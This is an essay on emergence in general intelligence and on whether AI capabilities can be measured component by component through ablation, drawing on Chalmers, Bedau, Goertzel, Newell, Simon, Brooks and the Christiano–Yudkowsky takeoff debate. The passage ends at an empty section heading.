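# Strong emergence in general intelligence and whether capabilities can be validated component by component

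## What it means to validate an intelligent system part by part

To validate a system component by component, engineers add or remove one part at a time, measure what changes, and keep the part if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Much of engineering works this way. A component can be anything separable, such as a module, a training method, a mechanism that a neural network has learned or, in an organism, a gene. Researchers disagree about whether the method can work for general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems, because some think this ability appears only when many mechanisms operate together.

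Suppose a team halfway through building a general-purpose AI agent adds a memory module that stores and retrieves what happened in earlier tasks. The agent's average score on the team's usual tests does not change. The module may be useless, or the tests may contain no task long enough to need a memory. The module may also depend on a planner that the team has not written yet, since stored experience helps little when nothing in the system can act on it. The team cannot tell from the score which explanation is right, but it still has to decide whether to keep the module. If it removes every part that brings no immediate gain, it may never reach a system whose parts help only in combination, but if it keeps every such part because other parts might one day make it useful, no test result will ever give it a reason to remove a bad one.

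### Components, metrics and interactions

Baking gives a small example with the same structure. A baker wants a taller loaf and considers two changes to a plain dough of flour and water: adding yeast, and letting the dough rest for two hours before baking. The yeast and the rest are the components, and the metric is the height by which the baker judges the loaf. Suppose the loaf is 3 cm tall with neither component, 3 cm with either one alone, and 9 cm with both. An ablation removes one component from a working system to see what changes. Here, leaving the yeast out of the full recipe makes the loaf 6 cm shorter.

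Components interact when the effect of one depends on which others are present. The interaction between two components equals the result with both, minus the result with each one alone, plus the result with neither. For the loaf, that is 9 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 6 cm. It would be zero if the two effects simply added up.

The yeast adds no height to plain dough, but removing it from the finished recipe makes the loaf 6 cm shorter, and both measurements are correct. Removal can count the same effect twice. Leaving out the yeast makes the loaf 6 cm shorter and so does leaving out the resting time, for a total of 12 cm, although the finished loaf is only 6 cm taller than the plain one. Removal can also miss a useful part. If the recipe includes baking powder, leaving out either the powder or the yeast may make very little difference, because the other still raises the dough. A baker who weighed the loaves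 instead of measuring their height would conclude that neither the yeast nor the resting time did anything.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word "ablation" into the field from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had designed every part of these systems, yet they could not tell how much each part contributed. Ablation can show this only if the system still works to some degree when a part is missing. If the system fails completely no matter which part engineers remove, they learn that every part is necessary but not which parts matter more. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, thought that their colleagues were wasting opportunities to understand the expensive machines they built, and urged them to evaluate their work at each stage of research.

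The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a small neural network of 27 million parameters from the Singapore laboratory Sapient. Its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. They credited a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module works with a fast one. In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested the model's components and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. When the testers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same size and changed nothing else, the score came within about 5 percentage points of the original. Much more of the performance came from a part that the developers had hardly described, an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for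 another attempt. A single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled it.

In the same experiments, the benefit of the hierarchical design depended on the number of passes through the outer loop. With one pass, it did as well as the plain transformer. With more passes it pulled ahead, and then the gap narrowed again. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since ARC Prize notes that HRM uses more than a transformer with the same number of parameters. Like the team with the memory module, a team that tested the hierarchical modules before writing the outer loop would have seen no gain, and could not have told from the score that a modest one would come later. The testers could detect this interaction because they had a finished system to take apart.

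Interactions between parts may be harder to manage in cognitive systems. Engineers usually assume that they can add a new facility without redesigning the existing ones, and classical AI adopted this assumption. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) questions whether it will hold for cognitive systems, where a new capability may force some reorganisation of the rest. If the rest has to be reorganised, the measured effect of a new part includes the effects of those changes.

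### Strong and weak emergence

People who defend parts that show no gain often say that intelligence is "emergent". Philosophers use the word for properties of a whole that depend on its parts and yet have some autonomy from them, which is the general notion given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. They disagree about what kind of autonomy this is.

Most later writers use the distinction that the philosopher David Chalmers drew between strong and weak emergence. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002), a workshop text that became the 2006 chapter *Strong and weak emergence*, defines a high-level phenomenon as strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level, and as weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the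 only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains still could not work out what it is like to see red. But he thinks an unlimited intellect that had all the physical facts and the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) makes the weaker notion more exact. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the external conditions and the rule the system's parts follow from one moment to the next, but only by simulating the system step by step. For a closed system, the external conditions are just the starting arrangement. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell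 dies if it had fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. One arrangement of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly, and nobody knows a shortcut for finding out whether it ever stops. People ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Chalmers and Bedau explain weak emergence differently, and the difference matters for prediction. For Chalmers, what counts as unexpected depends partly on the observer. Bedau treats the need for simulation as a fact about the system, so even a calculator of unlimited power would have to run through the steps, only faster. He found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use in science. The survey *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) says that scientists who speak of emergence almost always mean the weak kind.

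Debates on AI use the word "emergence" more loosely. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two uses of the word, one for anything a network can do that nobody explicitly designed and the other for abilities that arise suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Neither is strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, although the language often suggests it. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) writes that a network's capabilities cannot be deduced from the behaviour of its individual neurons. That is true of neurons considered one at a time, but Chalmers's test allows deduction from all the low-level facts, including how the neurons connect. Havlík also grants that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, and he calls prediction "practically impossible", which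 is a weaker claim than saying that deduction is impossible. Chalmers listed networks of simple units among the cases where the high-level behaviour is deducible, perhaps with great difficulty. The physicist Paul Davies, quoted by Closer to Truth, argues more generally that if the lower-level rules already determine everything that happens, there is no room for additional principles. A program on a digital computer is about as clear a case of this as one could find. Whether such a program could be conscious is a separate question, but what it can do follows from its code, weights and inputs.

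### Why the objection does not need strong emergence

If general intelligence were strongly emergent, no amount of studying the modules' specifications would let engineers deduce that the assembled system would be intelligent. But they could still switch the memory module off and watch the ability disappear, switch it on again and watch the ability return, and repeat this in a hundred copies. Chalmers's definition concerns whether facts about the whole can be deduced from facts about the parts, whereas an experiment needs only a regular connection between the part and the ability. Chalmers accepts such a connection for consciousness. He holds that conscious states remain "systematically correlated with physical states", so that duplicating a brain state would duplicate the experience. Anaesthetists rely on that kind of regularity without being able to derive experience from neurons. A property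 would be beyond experiment only if it came and went with no regular relation to the parts, which is a much stranger thesis than strong emergence.

Weak emergence is even easier to study by experiment. Bedau says that observation is generally the only way to discover the laws of such systems. In one computer model of evolving creatures, he and his colleagues gave each creature a gene for its own mutation rate. When those genes drifted at random, the mutation rates wandered. When natural selection acted on them, the rates fell into a narrow band in which the population gathered food efficiently. This comparison is close to an ablation, because removing selection removes the pattern. When the researchers then scrambled all the creatures' behavioural genes at once, the mutation rates shot up before slowly returning to the band. Nobody could have derived this pattern from the rules without running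 the model, but the experiments still showed what it depended on.

Interactions between parts mislead a team that tests one part at a time, and such interactions are common. An XOR gate, a circuit whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, shows this. Chalmers mentions such gates as a trivial case of a whole with properties that its parts lack, an obvious consequence of how the parts fit together. Yet turning on one input switches the output on if the other input is off, and off if the other input is on. Anyone who tested the first input with the second held in one state would get its effect backwards for the other state. The team with the flat score therefore has a real difficulty, and would have it even if every fact about its agent could be deduced by hand.

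### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about emergence in AI often conflate three claims: that ability increases abruptly, that nobody can predict the increase, and that nobody can measure what a single part contributes. Evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for the others.

Predicting how a system will behave is different from measuring what each part contributes. A lamp wired in series with ten switches lights only when all ten are closed. Anyone with the wiring diagram can predict this jump, but whether testing a switch reveals its contribution depends on how many others are closed. When all ten are closed, opening any one turns the lamp off. When only six are closed, closing a seventh has no visible effect. The R pentomino, a five-cell starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, is the reverse case. Its evolution is very hard to predict, but one can test what a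 cell contributes by deleting it and running the program again. Measurement can also fail without any jump, as when hundreds of parts each add a little ability and noise in the tests hides every contribution.

The best-known definition of emergent abilities in language models comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. As quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), it says that emergent abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and "thus" nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition, for instance, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. A line through the first two points would have missed the third. But the failure of one prediction method on one curve has no bearing on whether researchers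 could show, by removing a component of the largest model, that the addition depends on it. Krakauer and colleagues question what "cannot be predicted" means in this definition. They also reject the link between emergence and jumps. Fluid dynamics is a standard example of emergence because it describes water by a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking molecules, and it requires no abrupt change.

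In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel and Wigmore, who are designers of an AI system, imagine a mind that needs ten components and can hardly do anything with only six or seven. They conclude that good tests of partial progress may be impossible. The ten-component picture alone implies only that the overall performance of a half-built system is a poor guide to progress. Engineers might still be able to examine a component in some other way, or measure its contribution once the whole system works. To support their conclusion, Goertzel and Wigmore also suppose that for any given task some simpler, specialised program will outperform the half-built mind. They acknowledge that this is much stronger than their original idea.

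### Three views of the flat score

On the threshold view, a system that lacks a few needed components shows little of the final ability. This could be because its processes must help one another (Goertzel's hypothesis of cognitive synergy) or because general intelligence is all or nothing, "with nothing in-between", as the forum essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* puts it. On the gradualist view, slightly worse but still useful versions of an ability come before the full one. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) even suggests that general intelligence may already be arriving through the steady accumulation of specialised skills. On the attribution view, engineers can measure a component's contribution within the system, provided they also measure its interactions. One method is to use Shapley values, which average what a component adds over every order in which the parts could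 be added.

Each camp would give the team with the memory module different advice. A believer in thresholds would tell the team to keep building, while a gradualist would ask why a useful memory has not yet helped with even one easy task. A proponent of the attribution view would want the module tested again alongside a planner, even a crude one, on tasks long enough to need a memory.

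## The view that a partly built mind shows little of the final ability

The team with the memory module should keep building only if it has a reason to expect a sound design to score badly at this stage. Ben Goertzel, a designer of OpenCog, has tried to give such a reason. OpenCog is an open-source system meant to reach general intelligence by combining several learning and reasoning programs around a shared memory.

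### Ten components that need one another

Goertzel and Wigmore began by observing that researchers can easily name feats that would show a machine has reached human level, such as earning a university degree under the same marking as other students. Nobody has a comparable way to show that a machine is 25% or 50% of the way there. In one proposed test, the "coffee test", a robot enters an ordinary house and has to work out how to make coffee. In another, a system reads a story and answers questions about it. For each test, some researchers think that only a system well on its way to general intelligence could pass, while others expect somebody to pass with a program written for the purpose. The only way to find out is for many people to try hard for a long time.

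Their explanation starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that the components of a mind must help one another. In their example of a mind with ten components, a system with six or seven can hardly do anything, and one with eight is still badly impaired. The ten components are only an illustration. They suspect that many different sets of parts would work, and that the same pattern could appear in a system with no distinct parts, only continuously varying quantities.

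Synergy by itself would make a half-built mind weak, but that mind might still beat every other system at some task, which its builders could cite as progress. Goertzel and Wigmore rule this out with a stronger supposition, which they call "tricky" cognitive synergy. It holds that every task has a specialised program that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six can. They reason that a part that has to cooperate with many others needs a flexibility that a stand-alone program can do without, so it may be more complicated and harder to build. In OpenCog, they had found that preparing a process for tight integration tended to take more work than preparing a similar one for use on its own. If they are right, a specialised program will outperform the partly built mind on every test of partial progress.

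Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, recognised part of this from patients with brain injuries. Tests can reliably show that a patient has trouble planning, but planning draws on many processes, and clinicians can't tell from the score which one the injury damaged. He wanted simpler tasks that isolate one process, but noted that these are probably the tasks that specialised AI solves most easily. There is also some evidence from his field against the ten-component picture. By studying injuries to particular areas, neuropsychologists have divided planning and self-control into parts that can fail separately, which would be difficult if a mind collapsed whenever it lost three or four parts of any kind.

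### What the formal model adds

Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to define exactly what it means for processes to help one another. A process is "stuck" when it has no move that it can confidently expect to bring the system closer to its goals. To put a number on this, Goertzel takes each pattern that the process might try to bring about and multiplies four quantities:

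- how far the pattern would further the system's goals
- how much evidence supports that estimate
- how probable it is that the process can produce the pattern with the resources it has
- how reliable that probability is

The process's confidence is the largest product, and its stuckness is one minus that confidence. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. For three processes, Goertzel counts the situations in which exactly two are stuck.

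He also conjectures that synergy saves effort. Suppose a system has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to determine whether Bob is helpful. It could use logical inference alone, or it could translate the problem into terms that a second process, such as evolutionary learning, can use, let that process take the step, and translate the answer back. Where there is synergy, Goertzel expects the second method to take much less effort. The two processes must be similar enough for translation to be easy, but not so similar that they get stuck in the same places.

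This definition alone does not imply a threshold. Suppose a full system has ten processes, and each situation it meets requires exactly one of them, with all ten needed equally often. A system with seven of the processes can handle 70% of situations. If a task consists of one situation, each added process raises the success rate by ten percentage points. But when a task requires getting through twenty independent situations in a row, the seven-process system has a success rate of 0.7^20, which is less than one in a thousand.

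| Processes present | One-step tasks completed | Twenty-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 7 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 90% | 12% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The same system produces results much like Goertzel and Wigmore's example on twenty-step tasks, and what looks like steady progress on one-step tasks. In this simple case, a team could use shorter tasks to see the value of each new process. Shorter tasks are also the easiest to write a specialized program for.

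Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, attributes the need for synergy to limited computing resources. Theorists have designs that would be extraordinarily intelligent on paper but would need an infeasible amount of computation. A mind that lacks a component may therefore need more time and computation for a task it could in principle do, and so fail under a time limit. A team that recorded how much time and computation each attempt used, and not only whether it succeeded, might notice a useful component earlier.

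Goertzel called his application of the model to OpenCog "hand-wavy". The model adds a measurable quantity to the threshold view, but it is not evidence that real minds have a threshold.

### Local rules and separate findings

Richard Loosemore, a researcher in AI and cognitive science, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the connections between components. He argues that the behaviour of a complex system can be regular even though no one could work out by analysis how it relates to the local rules. He calls this a global-local disconnect, and it is close to what Bedau means by weak emergence. Loosemore argues that minds have this disconnect by comparing them with systems known to have it. Those systems tend to have parts that depend on one another in tangled, nonlinear ways, and he finds such parts in every proposal for an intelligent system once its designers explain how it will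 learn and develop.

A working mind might then need a few mechanisms that make no sense to its designers, such as one that adjusts a quantity unlike any belief or goal. Nobody could deduce that these mechanisms were necessary, and no amount of tuning would bring a system without them up to human level. In a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, Loosemore described the problem as a mapping from possible mechanisms to possible behaviours. He expects that slightly better behaviour will often require a very large change of mechanism, rather than the small one engineers hope for, so a team tuning a mediocre system stops making progress and has no idea why. He would start from a design as close as possible to the human mind, because he thinks evolution found a region where the mapping is relatively smooth. Goertzel agreed that the difficulty extends inside the modules, but thought careful analysis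 could still find a design that works.

If Loosemore is right, a team cannot derive a mind on paper and may not be able to reach one by small improvements. The team can still run experiments, including ablations of mechanisms that nobody can explain. Loosemore wants AI researchers to run many more experiments on large numbers of different systems.

Allen Newell had a related worry about psychology, where the parts were experimental findings. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) commented on symposium papers that he thought excellent. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions that they used to explain them, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. He doubted that thirty more years of this would add up to a theory of the mind. In one of his examples, people who hear different items in each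 ear at the same time find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about whether the cause was the time needed to switch between ears. *Science* had just published a new explanation, based on how long each item has to stay in memory, and Newell was sure that it would not settle the question either.

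He thought the findings did not fit together because experimenters were leaving out the control structure, which in a computer program determines what operation runs next. People can do the same task by different methods, and without a model of control nobody can say which methods are possible, so someone can always propose another one to explain the old data. Averaging over methods can also hide how people do the task. When David Klahr timed people judging the number of dots in a small group, each extra dot seemed to take 66 milliseconds. When Klahr kept only the answers that one person gave without moving their eyes, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

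This gives the threshold view limited support. Newell complained that measurements of parts need a model of the whole to connect them. He did not say that the parts show nothing until the whole exists. He proposed three ways to get such a model: write programs complete enough to perform the experimental task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or build a single program that does many small tasks. He also described a thesis by Donald Dansereau that went some way towards this by modelling how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau timed each basic operation in separate small experiments and used those times to predict performance on the whole task. Tests of single parts were useful there because a model specified how the parts fitted together.

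Six years later Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, replied that psychologists could win the game of twenty questions, and that papers at a new symposium showed how. The two men may not have disagreed much. Of the papers Newell discussed, he thought Simon and William Chase's paper on chess skill came closest to a complete model. Newell also exempted AI from his complaint, because new AI programs kept doing everything their predecessors did "and more besides".

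### Nineteen insights out of twenty

A similar argument applies to ideas. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one and would already transform the world almost as fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the intelligence of a system with all 20.

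Yudkowsky's example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Most of its technology already existed, yet its play broke the earlier trend. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the earlier cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

These cases show that Christiano's inference can fail, which is all Yudkowsky meant them to show. They are weaker evidence about what a nearly complete mind could do. How many people use a currency depends partly on how many others use it, so a rival that is almost as good may end up with no users. This example is about impact, but the team with the memory module wants to know about ability. AlphaGo is a better example because playing Go is an ability, but the 95% figure depends on what counts as an insight.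 Yudkowsky's list of older technology in AlphaGo includes matrix multiplication, and by that standard almost any new program is 95% old.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases fewer than one other on average and runs away if each releases more than one, and a little extra uranium can make the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intelligence has at least one such threshold, because human and chimpanzee brains are so alike. They suggest that many factors may each have had to be good enough before they could combine, and that current AI may be missing long-term memory, or any of a dozen other things. They say that their main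 argument about the danger of AI does not depend on these possibilities.

A chain reaction also shows that engineers can sometimes see a threshold coming. If each neutron releases k others on average, and k is below one, a single neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting the first. That makes 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. The pile may produce hardly any useful power even at 0.99, but engineers can tell from the neutron count that it is approaching the threshold.

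### General intelligence as all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis, whose forum essay was quoted earlier ("with nothing in-between"), holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares this to Turing-completeness, which a set of rules for manipulating data has if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A set that falls just short will be unable to do some computations, however much time and memory it gets. Ruthenis thinks human thought is similarly universal. People can form a concept of anything from a particle to a market, treat it as an object with its own rules, and reason about it until they run out of memory or time. He argues that any agent in a world larger than its own mind would need this capacity, because it cannot know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.

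Test scores need not jump when generality first appears. Ruthenis thinks the general component will probably be fairly powerful from the start, but he allows that it might begin with very little computing power and that specialised habits might override it most of the time. Its effect on behaviour would then be tiny, and tests of the whole system could miss it even though it is the most important component.

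The comparison with Turing-completeness can also support the opposite conclusion. Some very simple systems are Turing-complete, including a computer with only one instruction. If general intelligence is like that, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago and improved gradually since. Ruthenis answers that general intelligence also needs a critical mass of concepts and rules of thumb to work with. But a system can have more or fewer of those, so ability should presumably grow as they accumulate.

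### What losing to a specialist shows

Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that any test will be easier for some simple specialist than for a partly built mind. But a partly built mind could lose to specialists on every test and still show progress. Suppose that specialists score 90 out of 100 on every task, and that an unfinished general system scores 4 with six components, 9 with seven and 25 with eight. A team that compares the system with last month's version can see it improve. The conclusion that no test would show progress also requires the assumption that the system's own score hardly changes. Tricky synergy does not imply this. Ordinary synergy comes closer, since it implies that a system with six or seven components can hardly do anything, but an easier task might still show a difference between six components and seven.

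The hypothesis is also narrower than the conclusion, because it compares specialists only with sets of six components. A system with eight or nine might still beat them. Its central assumption has become harder to defend since 2011, because general language models now beat specialised programs at many tasks despite being incomplete.

Having a specialist program for every task differs from having one program that can do them all. In the discussion under the essay, Goertzel suggested a test based on this difference. AI systems would face a wide variety of unannounced tasks, so that nobody could prepare a collection of specialists. He thought this was promising but would be complicated. He predicted that most general systems would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness, and that their performance would then jump and keep improving steadily. Because the test excludes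 specialists, this prediction depends only on ordinary synergy.

Goertzel also conceded in the same discussion that a team working within one approach can measure its progress if it has confidence in that approach. The difficulty is finding a measure based purely on what the system accomplishes, which would also convince people who doubt the theory behind it. This is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody can test partial progress. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still described measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic", and researchers are still proposing new ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for instance, lists human cognitive abilities and proposes a way to evaluate AI systems on them.

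### Whether the view excuses any lack of results

The view that good designs produce nothing impressive for years gives developers a ready excuse for having no impressive results. Goertzel and Wigmore say that developers should not worry much about compelling intermediate results, and that a lack of them may not mean that a project has taken the wrong path. They anticipate the suspicion that this is an excuse, and say that they would love to have a rigorous test, partly to convince sceptics and funders, and would celebrate if anyone found one.

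There is no reason to doubt that proponents of this view are sincere, but their sincerity does not help anyone choose between projects. On their view, a sound design with six of its ten parts built would score close to zero, and so would a hopeless one. A score near zero would therefore not be evidence for or against a project.

Loosemore's version is even harder to test. He said that if he was right, researchers would never find clear evidence of it. They would make small advances in separate areas but never join them together, which he thought was a fair description of AI's first fifty years. But the same thing would happen if intelligence were just difficult to build. More recent progress does not fit his description well. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* acknowledges that, according to the evaluation organisation METR, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has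 grown roughly exponentially for several years.

Goertzel's formal model suggests a better test. If two processes have synergy, one should often be able to continue when the other is stuck, and engineers can count how often this happens in a system that contains only those two. The team with the memory module could write down how often it expects the memory to help a simple planner, then connect the two. If the planner keeps getting stuck and the memory almost never helps, the team has evidence against its design long before it builds the other eight components. When Goertzel published the model, nobody had studied this systematically even for clustering and concept blending, two ways of forming new concepts in OpenCog that he thought clearly helped each other.

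## The view that useful ability arrives in steps

Gradualists think that complicated things usually grow out of simpler things that already worked, so they doubt that a sound design has to look worthless until its last few parts are in place. An early argument for this view comes from Herbert Simon, who later told psychologists that they could win Newell's game of twenty questions.

### Two watchmakers

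Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and both often have to stop to answer the telephone. Tempus loses his shop because an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down, and he has to start again. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He prospers because an interruption undoes only the piece he is working on.

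Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 uninterrupted steps in a row, and fewer than 50 attempts in a million succeed. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten steps each (100 small groups, ten larger units and the watch itself), and about nine attempts in ten succeed. On average, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated about 4,000 times as long because he counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and take all ten.

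Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1% per step, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120, so Tempus takes only one and a half times as long.

Simon applied the parable to evolution. How long a complex form takes to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are, so most complex things in nature should consist of parts within parts. He warned against taking his numbers seriously because they rested on unrealistic assumptions.

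Hora's groups of ten parts hold together but can't tell the time, so the parable shows only that a builder needs stable intermediate stages. Gradualists make the stronger claim that these stages will be useful. Stability and usefulness are more closely linked in evolution, because every ancestor of a living organism had to survive. But an engineering team can choose to keep a useless module for years, which is roughly what people who believe in thresholds recommend.

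### The safe that clicks

Another of Simon's examples is closer to the problem of the team with the memory module. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need an average of fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. Each click confirms one component, whatever the others are set to. Simon thought that people solve problems by following clues of this kind, and that a partial result they can recognise as progress serves the same purpose as one of Hora's stable groups.

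On the threshold view, building a mind is like opening a safe that stays silent until most of the dials are right. In an intermediate case, the dials work in pairs, and a click comes only when both dials of a pair are right. Turning one dial at a time usually produces no click. But a pair has only 10,000 settings, so a burglar who knows which dials belong together can open the safe in about 25,000 attempts, which is fifty times as many as before but still possible. Parts can depend on one another without making the search hopeless, as long as the dependence stays within small groups.

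Simon calls this kind of structure nearly decomposable. The links within its parts are strong, and the links between parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, only the other rooms' average temperatures affect it, so one thermometer per room is enough.

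If an AI agent had this structure, the team could test its memory module with a rough stand-in for the planner, because only the planner's general behaviour would matter. But Simon described an exception in economies, where most prices depend mainly on a few other goods, while consumer spending has strong links to nearly everything. A memory that every other component reads from and writes to may be a similar exception.

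Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. He thought they were common in nature partly because they have had time to evolve, but he also considered another possible explanation, that systems without this structure may be too hard for people to understand or even notice. Loosemore, who finds tangled dependence in every serious proposal for an intelligent system, could accept all of Simon's mathematics and still deny that it applies to minds.

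### Building a complete creature at every stage

The roboticist Rodney Brooks turned the preference for working intermediate stages into a method. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, he proposed that engineers build a complete "creature" at each stage, run it in the real world, and add abilities one layer at a time. The first layer of his robot Allen only kept it from bumping into things. With that layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room and moved away when somebody approached. A second layer made it wander about. A third made it look for distant places and head for them, which overrode the wandering but left the obstacle avoidance running. Jordanous (2020), in a historical study also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, describes the approach as inspired by evolution, with layers of reactive behaviour that operated independently.

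This differs from testing modules in isolation. A team that tests a planner alone has to supply the inputs that would normally come from the rest of the system, and these are usually too clean. The planner may do well with a programmer's tidy list of the objects in a room but badly with the list that a camera produces. Brooks could compare a robot that avoided obstacles with the same robot after he added a layer that made it wander, so his measurements included the new layer's interactions with the rest of the robot.

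Brooks's method also offers a different way to approach Goertzel and Wigmore's ten-component mind. A team can finish a small creature that needs only two or three abilities and then build on it, rather than build six parts of a large system and find that it does nothing. The team with the memory module could choose one simple errand and give the agent a crude planner and a crude memory that are just good enough for it, before improving either.

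The method has drawbacks. It measures a layer only on top of earlier layers. If Brooks had tested wandering without obstacle avoidance, it would have looked harmful, because the robot would have driven into the walls. His rule also excludes any design whose parts are useful only when many of them are present. If general intelligence needs such a design, a team that follows Brooks could build better and better simple robots without ever achieving general intelligence.

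*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient, even for researchers who want to study complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them take less money, effort and expertise.

### A slightly worse version first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that powerful AI would arrive gradually. He reasoned that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly badly than how to do it well, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. He also gave a financial argument, in a passage that he and Yudkowsky discussed. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it,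 and profited in the meantime. Christiano made the checkable prediction that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

He gave a similar answer to people who think that general intelligence is all or nothing. If generality is very useful, he argued, designers will try to get it as early as they can, even if the system is slow or expensive, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible, but did not think it ruled out a rapid rise once somebody gave such a system a hundred times more computing power.

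A harder case for Christiano is the "missing gear", a last piece that makes everything else work. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the debate, distinguishes this from a "secret sauce", which would be a major conceptual breakthrough, whereas a missing gear can be small. Yudkowsky wrote that removing a few simple gears with 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. Christiano answered that key insights of this kind do not seem common in the history of technology and that earlier applications of AI had depended on them relatively little, and he asked for good historical examples. He also replied that he did not yet understand the argument for a related idea, that understanding suddenly "clicks" because everything in the world is entangled with everything else.

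Yudkowsky himself pointed out a limit to the gear comparison, in a remark that the wiki page quotes. A machine that stops when a gear is removed must have been built around that gear. Evolution cannot produce a mind that way, because the animal has to work before the last gear is in place. The same caution applies to ablation, where removing a part from a finished system may do great damage even if the system worked tolerably well before the part was added, since engineers may have redesigned everything else to rely on it.

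In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which is a fair description of the next few years. But they disagreed even about the evidence they already had. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's programming model Codex had appeared one day at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought the first version was nearly useless and its successors would improve smoothly.

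Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. A team that tests its system once a year could miss most of this progress and conclude that the system's ability had jumped.

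### Why large jumps should be rare

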